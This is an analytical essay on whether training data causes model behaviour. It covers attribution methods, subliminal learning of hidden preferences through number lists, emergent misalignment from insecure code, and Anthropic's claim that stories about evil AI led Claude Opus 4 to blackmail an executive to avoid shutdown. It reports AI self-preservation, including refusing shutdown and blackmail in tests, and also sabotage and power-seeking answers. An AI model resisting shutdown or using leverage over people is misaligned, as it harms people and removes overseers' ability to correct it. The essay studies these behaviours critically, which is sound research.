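Resemblance is an even poorer guide to the origin of mistakes. For 1,592 facts that the model got wrong, only 7.1% of the top passages stated its wrong answer, and many of those "wrong" answers were acceptable alternatives. If a model gives 1851 as the year Dunmarrow was founded, no page may state this, and the model may have learned to guess that year from pages about neighbouring towns.

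The gap between the two tests may be narrowing. TrackStar more often found passages that state the fact as models got larger and trained for longer, which suggests that better models rely more on such passages. Current models have far more than 8 billion weights, so resemblance may be a better guide to where they learned their facts. This may not apply to themes, since no passage states a theme the way it states a fact.

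### What a similarity score leaves out

Li and colleagues show that similarity does measure a kind of influence exactly, but for an odd sort of training. Suppose that a model represents each text x by a list of features φ(x), and computes its output as w·φ(x), where w stands for the weights of its last layer. Suppose also that a training step always raises the output for the training example xₖ, so that w changes by ηφ(xₖ). The output for a question q then rises by

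$$\eta\,\langle\phi(q),\phi(x_k)\rangle$$

If training raises the output for every example, whatever the example says, then an example's influence on an output equals the similarity between the two texts multiplied by the step size.

An example's influence in training depends on its content. A page that says Dunmarrow was founded in 1847 and one that gives the date as 1851 are about equally similar to a question about the town's founding, but training on the second makes "1847" a less likely answer. A similarity score also doesn't measure how much the model still has to learn from a page. Scores based on word counts, like BM25, ignore word order too, though Grosse and colleagues found that influence almost vanishes when the order of the key phrases is reversed.

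Some developers offer similarity search as an explanation of what their model does. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model that builds its predictions largely from concepts that people can understand. Its score for each output token is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and a remainder, so the developers can calculate how much each concept contributed. They trace outputs to training data in a different way:

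1. A separate, smaller model turned each of about 11 billion pieces of training text into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. When Steerling produces an output, the system averages its internal representation of that output, and a small network translates the result into the other model's format.
3. A search returns the pieces of training text whose numbers are closest.

Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this is "a scalable proxy for influence rather than a faithful or causal account". But they write in the abstract that the model "attributes" outputs to training data. A user who sees a ranked list of sources next to an exact breakdown by concept may well assume that the two are equally reliable.

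When tested on pieces of text already in the index, the search returned the right piece among the top ten 96.8% of the time. This is good evidence that the search finds similar text, but not that the text it finds influenced the output. The search could return a page just as readily if someone had added it to the index without Steerling ever having trained on it.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

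In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a love of owls by training on lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download:

1. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time.
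2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, and threw away any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They fine-tuned a control student on lists from a copy that had no instruction about animals.
5. They asked both students questions such as what their favourite animal was.

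The control student is important because fine-tuning on numbers might change a model's favourite animal regardless of their source. Results with Qwen2.5-7B broadly matched the original ones. In a further test with politicians, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a teacher that favoured him did so in about 78%. By the formula for the probability of necessity, at least 99.9% of the second student's Trump answers depended on the teacher's preference.

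Reading the lists would not reveal the source of these answers. For pandas, a simple classifier trained to tell the teacher's lists from the control lists scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. The students could still learn from differences that are tiny in each list but add up over 10,000 lists.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for such differences by replacing every number in the lists with a random draw from the teacher's overall number frequencies, which made the order meaningless. The new lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So part of the signal can be simply how often each number occurs. Statistical analysis might detect those frequencies, but they don't resemble a preference for elephants.

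#### Why the numbers work

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights, and their explanation relies on teacher and student sharing them. A simplified version goes as follows. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let Jₓ describe how the model's output for a prompt x changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by JₓΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

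$$\delta=\eta\,J_x^{\top}J_x\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle\delta,\Delta\rangle=\eta\,\lVert J_x\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ includes the change that made the teacher favor owls, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers can transfer some of that change. If the two models start from different weights, the student's J differs from the teacher's, so the inequality is not guaranteed to hold.

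This argument doesn't guarantee that the preference passes on. A student can get closer to the teacher overall and still end up with a weaker preference for owls. The argument also covers only teachers whose preference is in their weights. The teachers in the replication got theirs from an instruction, so it applies to them at best by analogy. In the replication, Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers with a preference for those animals.

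### How far the effect extends

Later experiments found that a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students under different settings and counted those that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. These are the results for Pythia:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
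|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance, but for most practical purposes the effect is small unless the models are closely related.

Skills can also pass from a teacher model to a student through unrelated training data. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was very good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from about 27% to 44% at counting letters, while a control student stayed at 27%. In a variant that trained fewer of the weights, the student reached 60%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, didn't improve.

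Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on while leaving the original weights unchanged. They found that the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it was tested with the same prompt used in training, but in 13% when it was tested without the prompt, not far above the original model's 9%.

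Calling the transfer an "artifact" seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all of a model's weights. But Nief and colleagues' main model was about forty times larger, so their finding may still hold for larger models. Some models also seem to show little or no transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost none in Ministral, and Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1.

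This fragility limits how often subliminal learning matters, but a few well-controlled counterexamples are enough to refute the view that influence requires resemblance. They are weak evidence about ordinary documents, however. A person presumably wrote the history society's page, so it can't carry the hidden preferences of a closely related model. The risk is greater for developers who train models on the output of other models, which is now common.

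### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Training data can also change answers on a different subject when its content is easy to see. Nief and colleagues cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on computer code with security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

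Whether this counts as influence without resemblance depends on how one describes the data. The insecure code and the hostile advice share no wording or subject. But someone who knows the result can easily find a common theme, since both could harm the person who asked for help.

A theme connecting the training data to the model's behavior would have been just as easy to find if the experiment had come out differently. If the model had only become a worse programmer, people would have said that it learned about code from code. If it had become careless about spelling, they could have said that it learned sloppiness. Fine-tuning showed which of these descriptions fit what the model had learned.

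### Why rare text is different

Resemblance and influence agree much better when the matching text is rare. Akyürek and colleagues ran a second test using invented facts about entities with names like "entity-4" and "entity-3300". The model couldn't have learned these facts from any other text or worked them out from other knowledge. On this test, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88, although the researchers had varied the names so that "entity-4" in one sentence might be "IV-entity" in another.

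Suppose a developer plants a random twelve-digit code in one document. A model that didn't train on the document would complete the code correctly about once in 10¹² attempts. If a model that did train on it succeeds 5% of the time, all the measures indicate that the document influenced the output. Because the success rate without the document is so small, the match has a likelihood ratio of 5 × 10¹⁰, the document raises the rate by almost exactly five percentage points, and the probability that a correct answer needed the document is nearly 100%.

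A long verbatim match with a document, the kind Liu and colleagues search for, can be similarly strong evidence, but only if no other document contains the text. Extra copies weaken the evidence, just as they lower counterfactual memorization. A search of the whole corpus can count exact copies but may miss translations and paraphrases.

Even when an output matches a text that occurs only once in the corpus, the match isn't always good evidence that the text caused the output. A single page might state that 48,213 × 7,906 = 381,171,978, but a model that can multiply could produce that equation without having seen the page. The strength of the evidence depends on how rarely the model would produce the text without the document, and rarity in the corpus is only a rough guide to that.

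By that standard themes are seldom rare, because a model can usually produce them without any particular document.

### The missing sham attributions

The experiments above tested scores against models, but not how easily people find a link between a document and an unrelated output. A determined reader could probably find one even for the podcast about nineties nostalgia, since some people are nostalgic about the Cadillac brand.

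Medical trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a sham treatment. A sham attribution would be a document presented as the source of an output that it had no appreciable influence on. The closest thing in these experiments is the crude baseline of Akyürek and colleagues, which accepted any sentence containing the right answer. Comparing a method with this baseline tests whether the method does more than match answers, but doesn't test how readers respond to a sham attribution.

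A proper test could show readers an output and a document, then ask whether the document probably influenced the output and why. Half the documents would be the ones that an attribution method ranked highest, and the other half would be shams. They would appear in random order, and neither the readers nor the person running the test would know which were which. If readers accepted 60% of the real attributions and 50% of the shams, an acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

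Sham documents would work better if they matched the real ones in subject, length and genre but had no detectable effect on the output when removed from the training data. Random documents would be too easy to reject, because attribution methods tend to pick documents on the right subject. Removing the real documents would need to have a detectable effect, or the test would only compare one ranking with another. Readers should also write down in advance which similarities would convince them, so that they can't settle on a theme after seeing both texts.

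The strictest sham compares the same page with the answers of two models. Suppose the models give identical answers about Dunmarrow, but only one trained on the history society's page. A reader who compares the page with the answer has the same evidence in both cases. If the reader decides that the page influenced the answer, they must be wrong about the model that didn't train on it.

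## Whether stories about hostile AI caused models to blackmail

A user told an experimental assistant at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning and would like to continue. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to look for the training passages that contributed to this answer.

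"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" examined four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. To make the inverse Hessian manageable, it treated the network's layers separately and approximated each layer's part by a combination of much smaller matrices. It also compared each training passage with dozens of outputs together, so it had to compute the passage's gradient only once. This made it possible to search at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each.

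The behaviour measure was the log-probability of the whole answer. A score of 1 means that one more copy of the passage in the corpus would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1, which correspond to increases of more than about 11%, were rare.

For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, counts down to an engine firing, says it is sorry that the crew can't stay, and asks for the reasons. The second most influential was about a man dying of thirst in a desert who meets a snake. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared only short runs of words with the answer. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing" under their own authority, and another was about an Israeli government that had no right to "continue existing".

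### What the shared theme adds to the score

The passage's theme does not affect the calculation, but it makes the result much more convincing to readers. Those who would otherwise dismiss a score of 0.09 tend to pay attention to it when the passage is about Hal.

The theme does provide some evidence about the list as a whole. Suppose that one passage in 1,000 is about a machine or a person trying to survive. If the scores were noise, the chance that exactly five of the top ten passages would have this theme would be about one in four trillion. Such a list would show that the scores depend on what the passages are about. It wouldn't show that the scores predict the effect of retraining, because a search for texts with a similar meaning could produce the same list.

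Grosse and colleagues' choice of which passages to display also makes the themes look tidier than they should. They usually left out passages whose score came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often seemed irrelevant, but they acknowledge that they don't know whether those scores were errors or real influences. Hired readers judged most of the top passages relevant, but they saw no decoy passages for comparison. And a theme that covers both Hal and the man in the desert has to be as broad as "wanting to stay alive or stay together", which much fiction would match.

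If the scores are right, the desert passage suggests that the assistant's refusal came partly from stories about people, which counts against blaming stories about evil machines. The passage about Hal doesn't portray him as evil either. A crew member in it suspects that he is lonely.

Choosing passages by theme would also discard some with the highest scores. When a user asked for a plan to make paperclips, the assistant described a factory that defends itself against attempts to shut it down. One influential passage for the smallest model was the word "paper" repeated over and over, with a score of 0.910, while one for the largest model was an article about self-aware machines hiding their abilities, with a score of 0.075. Scores from different models aren't strictly comparable, but the repetitive passage seems to have had a real effect on the smallest model.

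Changing the word order of a training sentence tests more directly whether shared meaning is enough for it to influence an output. Grosse and colleagues invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various training sentences influenced the model to complete it with the name. Reworded sentences had a strong influence if the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less, and removing the mention of the presidency from it made no difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone. Similarly, a passage of English sentences, each followed by its Chinese translation, had an influence score of 0.116 for another translation into Chinese. When the Chinese came first in each pair, the score was 0.030.

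The researchers suggest that a model represents words it has already processed in its lower layers and prepares the words it will predict in its upper layers, so what it learns in one set of layers doesn't automatically carry over to the other. Actual training may overcome this in ways that influence functions don't capture. But the two sentences about Zorald Pfaff have the same theme, so a reader comparing them with the output would have no reason to expect such different scores.

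Grosse and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They checked the scores against the proximal Bregman response function, a local approximation, and not against retraining. They searched only a fraction of the corpus and used only some of the weights. The models they analysed had been through pretraining, the first stage of training on a large general corpus, but not the later fine-tuning that produces an assistant. The answers came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. The scores can therefore help explain how such an answer became available to a model before fine-tuning, but not why this assistant gave it.

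### The blackmail test

In a later Anthropic test, Claude Opus 4 had access to the email of an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and models from three other developers did so in about 80%. The researchers had designed the situation to put the models under pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that in a similar test before Claude Opus 4's release, the model's only real options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail.

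In May 2026 Anthropic said that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). According to Futurism's *Blame Game*, the company also said that post-training (the stages after pretraining) had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Futurism suspects Anthropic of shifting the blame to the public. That may be fair, but such a motive would not make the explanation false.

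The results from other developers' models are some evidence against a cause specific to Anthropic. They don't help identify stories about evil AI as the cause, because these models presumably all trained on such stories. As with Grünbaum's days in the city, we can't compare cases that have the supposed cause with cases that lack it.

The experiments behind the announcement are in a technical post by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. It considers three explanations for the blackmail:

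1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless accidentally encouraged it.
2. Other training, such as training for skills, had a harmful side effect.
3. Safety training didn't cover such situations, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers now think the third explanation largely accounts for the blackmail. At the time, most of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail test required Claude to act on its own with tools such as email.

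This explanation is broader than the public statement. Claude's pretraining data presumably also included crime novels, political scandals and news reports about human blackmailers. In one run that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the model wrote that it had to blackmail Kyle because shutting it down would stop it from serving American interests, the goal it had been given. A ruthless spy in a thriller might reason the same way. The post says only that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, which is a hypothesis about which part of the pretraining data the behaviour came from.

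### What the experiments compared

Kutasov and colleagues first varied the name of the AI in a related test, in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. This suggests that the good behaviour it learned in safety training depended partly on the name. The result also counts against the first explanation, since training that encouraged sabotage should have affected the character called Claude most. But it does little to explain where the misbehaviour under other names came from, and the model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

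Next, they tried to change how the model predicted AI characters would behave. They generated 14 million tokens of stories, none about blackmail, in which AIs follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. They trained a base model (one that has only been through pretraining) on the stories and then on ordinary chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. Training on the stories is an example of synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less in tests that gave it incentives to do harm.

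The comparison model wasn't trained on the stories or on a substitute, such as 14 million tokens of stories about gardening. So the experiment can't separate the effect of good AI characters from that of extra training on any fiction, or on stories about decent people. The effect of neutral stories might well be small, but measuring it would require a control group trained on them.

In a larger experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs together lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to an earlier set of documents also reduced misbehaviour, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling criticism or difficult conversations calmly. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features matter, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

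These experiments added good stories to models already pretrained on the internet. They didn't compare such models with ones whose pretraining data lacked stories about hostile AI, so they didn't measure the effect of those stories.

### From a remedy to a cause

Even if training on stories about well-behaved AI stops a model from blackmailing, that doesn't show that stories about hostile AI caused the blackmail. A remedy can work without removing the cause, as glasses do for short-sightedness.

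Under Grünbaum's partition requirement, a claim about the cause of an illness must be tested by comparing how often people fall ill with and without exposure to the supposed cause. A treatment trial compares how often patients recover with and without the treatment, so even a flawless trial doesn't provide that data. In the blackmail case, the good stories are the treatment and the hostile stories are the supposed cause. Kutasov and colleagues compared models with and without the good stories, but didn't make the same comparison for the hostile ones.

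A treatment's failure isn't decisive evidence about the cause either. In *The Hermeneutic Versus the Scientific Conception of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum says that therapeutic failure discredited a theory about Anna O., an early patient whose doctor, Josef Breuer, had traced her symptoms to events with similar themes. That inference seems hasty, since a fall can break a leg even if talking about the fall doesn't mend it.

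Other treatments also reduced misbehaviour, which weakens the inference that, because good stories reduce blackmail, bad stories must have caused it. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, including the blackmail test, fell from 22% to about 1%. The researchers also reduced misbehaviour by adding descriptions of tools to some of the chats used in safety training, even though the tools were of no use in those chats. Neither result is good evidence that bad advice or a lack of tool descriptions in the training data caused the blackmail.

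Anthropic's best reply is that it also tried to rule out the alternatives, as Cartwright recommends, rather than relying on the remedy alone. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, reports a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if post-training had been the source. In another experiment, the benefit of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour. These results fit the explanation that the tendency came from pretraining and post-training failed to remove it.

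That is a reasonable argument that the blackmail came from pretraining. It is less complete for skills training, because the scaled-down version concentrated on safety data. It also doesn't show whether the cause was stories about AI or something else in the pretraining corpus. To show that, Anthropic would have to rely on the remedy again, by arguing that if stories about bad AIs were the cause, stories about good AIs should work especially well.

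The argument has some force, but probably not much. Suppose that good stories would reduce blackmail with a probability of 90% if hostile stories caused it, and 70% if it came from other pretraining text, since good examples often help whatever the source of a bad habit. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.3. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the remedy's success would raise the probability of the first from 50% to about 56%. (The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks that good stories would rarely help in the second case will get a higher ratio.)

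Anthropic can also say that stopping the blackmail mattered more to it than finding the exact source. According to its public account, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. That is good evidence that the training as a whole worked, but it adds no support for the public statement about what originally caused the blackmail.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

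Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did change the pretraining data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, which trained on about 550 billion tokens:

- The first had an ordinary corpus.
- The second had a corpus from which a filter had removed most text about AI.
- The third had the ordinary corpus plus machine-written documents in which AIs make misaligned choices, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown.
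- The fourth had the ordinary corpus plus similar documents in which AIs make aligned choices, meaning ones that respect their developers' intentions.

The added documents took many forms, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, and made up about 1% of the training data. To test the models, the researchers described situations and offered two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. They had generated documents to match some of the questions but kept the others separate, to see whether any effect would extend to new situations. The percentages show how often each model chose the misaligned action:

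| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment in the second row comes closest to testing Anthropic's claim. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. The researchers replaced the removed documents with repeats of others, so the drop wasn't due to less training. This is evidence that text about AI, taken as a whole, makes a model of this kind more likely to choose misaligned actions.

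However, the filter removed far more than stories about hostile AI. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI. The model may have chosen fewer misaligned actions because it had trained on fewer stories about hostile AI, or because it had learned less from fiction, news or research papers about why an AI might resist being shut down.

The third row is a more direct test of the effect of hostile examples, and the result is much weaker. Adding millions of documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. This may be because the ordinary corpus already contained plenty of such text. If so, adding more might have little effect even if removing all of it would have a large one, as with several copies of the same page.

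The 51% figure is also hard to interpret. The researchers presented each pair of actions in both orders, so a model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action about half the time. An increase from 45% to 51% might mean that the model became slightly more hostile, or only that its choices became closer to random. The 9% in the last row is much more convincing because it is far from chance.

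The last two rows also allow a comparison that Kutasov and colleagues lacked. Both models trained on additional documents about AIs in similar situations, but the AIs in the two sets made opposite choices. The resulting gap of 42 points can hardly be due to extra training on fiction. The later Claude results agree with the last row, since good examples also improved the behaviour of larger models in a more realistic test.

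But another result from Tice and colleagues undermines the inference from remedy to cause. They added the documents about aligned AIs to the filtered corpus too, and the resulting model did about as well as the one trained on the ordinary corpus plus the same documents. The remedy therefore led to a low rate of misaligned choices whether or not the model had trained on most of the suspected text, so no one could tell from that rate alone which corpus the model had trained on.

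Post-training can change the effect of documents about misaligned AIs, and the models in the blackmail test had all been through it. After all four models had been through the same post-training, the one trained on extra documents about misaligned AIs chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that early bad examples may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect survived post-training. The same kind of document may therefore do harm or good depending on when a model trains on it.

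The experiment has other limits. Each of the four rows comes from a single training run, since a run took about 20,000 hours on a powerful chip. The researchers varied the wording of the questions but did not test how much the results would differ with another random seed. A gap of 42 points is unlikely to be due to the seed, but a gap of 6 could be. The models also only chose between two described actions, which is very different from finding an affair in someone's email and deciding to use it for blackmail.

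### The theme, one story and one threat

The broad claim that text about AI contributed to the blackmail is plausible and partly supported. Such text probably makes models more likely to behave badly when they have had no training beyond pretraining, and Claude's blackmail probably came largely from pretraining. The narrower claim that *hostile* portrayals were the original source rests mainly on the blackmail's resemblance to them and on the success of a remedy. It may well be true, since a model has to learn how AI characters behave from somewhere, but the direct evidence from adding such portrayals is mixed. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout pretraining, the effect was small, didn't extend to new questions and reversed after post-training. Adding them only near the end had a larger effect that survived post-training.

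There is almost no support for the claim that any single story caused a model to blackmail. Tice and colleagues removed about 46.5 billion tokens from the main pretraining corpus, or about 91 million passages of the length that Grosse and colleagues used. If the 14-point effect were spread evenly, each passage would account for about 0.00000015 points. Some passages presumably had a much larger effect, but nobody has measured which.

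The scores from 2023 don't fill this gap. When a user asked the experimental assistant about its goals, it answered that it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. A passage about a robot that disables its own off switch so that it can keep fetching coffee had a score of 0.088 for this answer. Taken at face value, that score means one more copy of the passage would make the answer about 9% more probable. But this is the probability of the exact wording, which the passage could raise by making other wordings less likely, without changing how often the assistant expresses the ambition. None of these scores is for a blackmail threat. Even a score of zero wouldn't show that the story about Hal played no part, since a story can contribute to an outcome that other stories would have produced without it.

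For a single threat, such as one message to Kyle, the relevant figure is the probability of necessity, which is the chance that the threat wouldn't have occurred without the suspected text. The results of Tice and colleagues allow a rough calculation for their small models. If text about AI never prevents a misaligned choice, the probability that a given misaligned choice depended on it is (45 − 31)/45, or about 31%, for the first set of questions and 45% for the other set, so most of the misaligned choices would have occurred anyway. The reversal after post-training makes that assumption doubtful, and without the assumption the first figure could be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

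Even this calculation isn't possible for Claude Opus 4. Its blackmail rate was 96%, but the formula also requires the rate for a similar model that never trained on stories about hostile AI. If that model would blackmail Kyle in 5% of runs, about 95% of Claude's threats depended on the stories. If it would do so in 80% of runs, because the test left it so few alternatives, only about 17% of Claude's threats depended on them.
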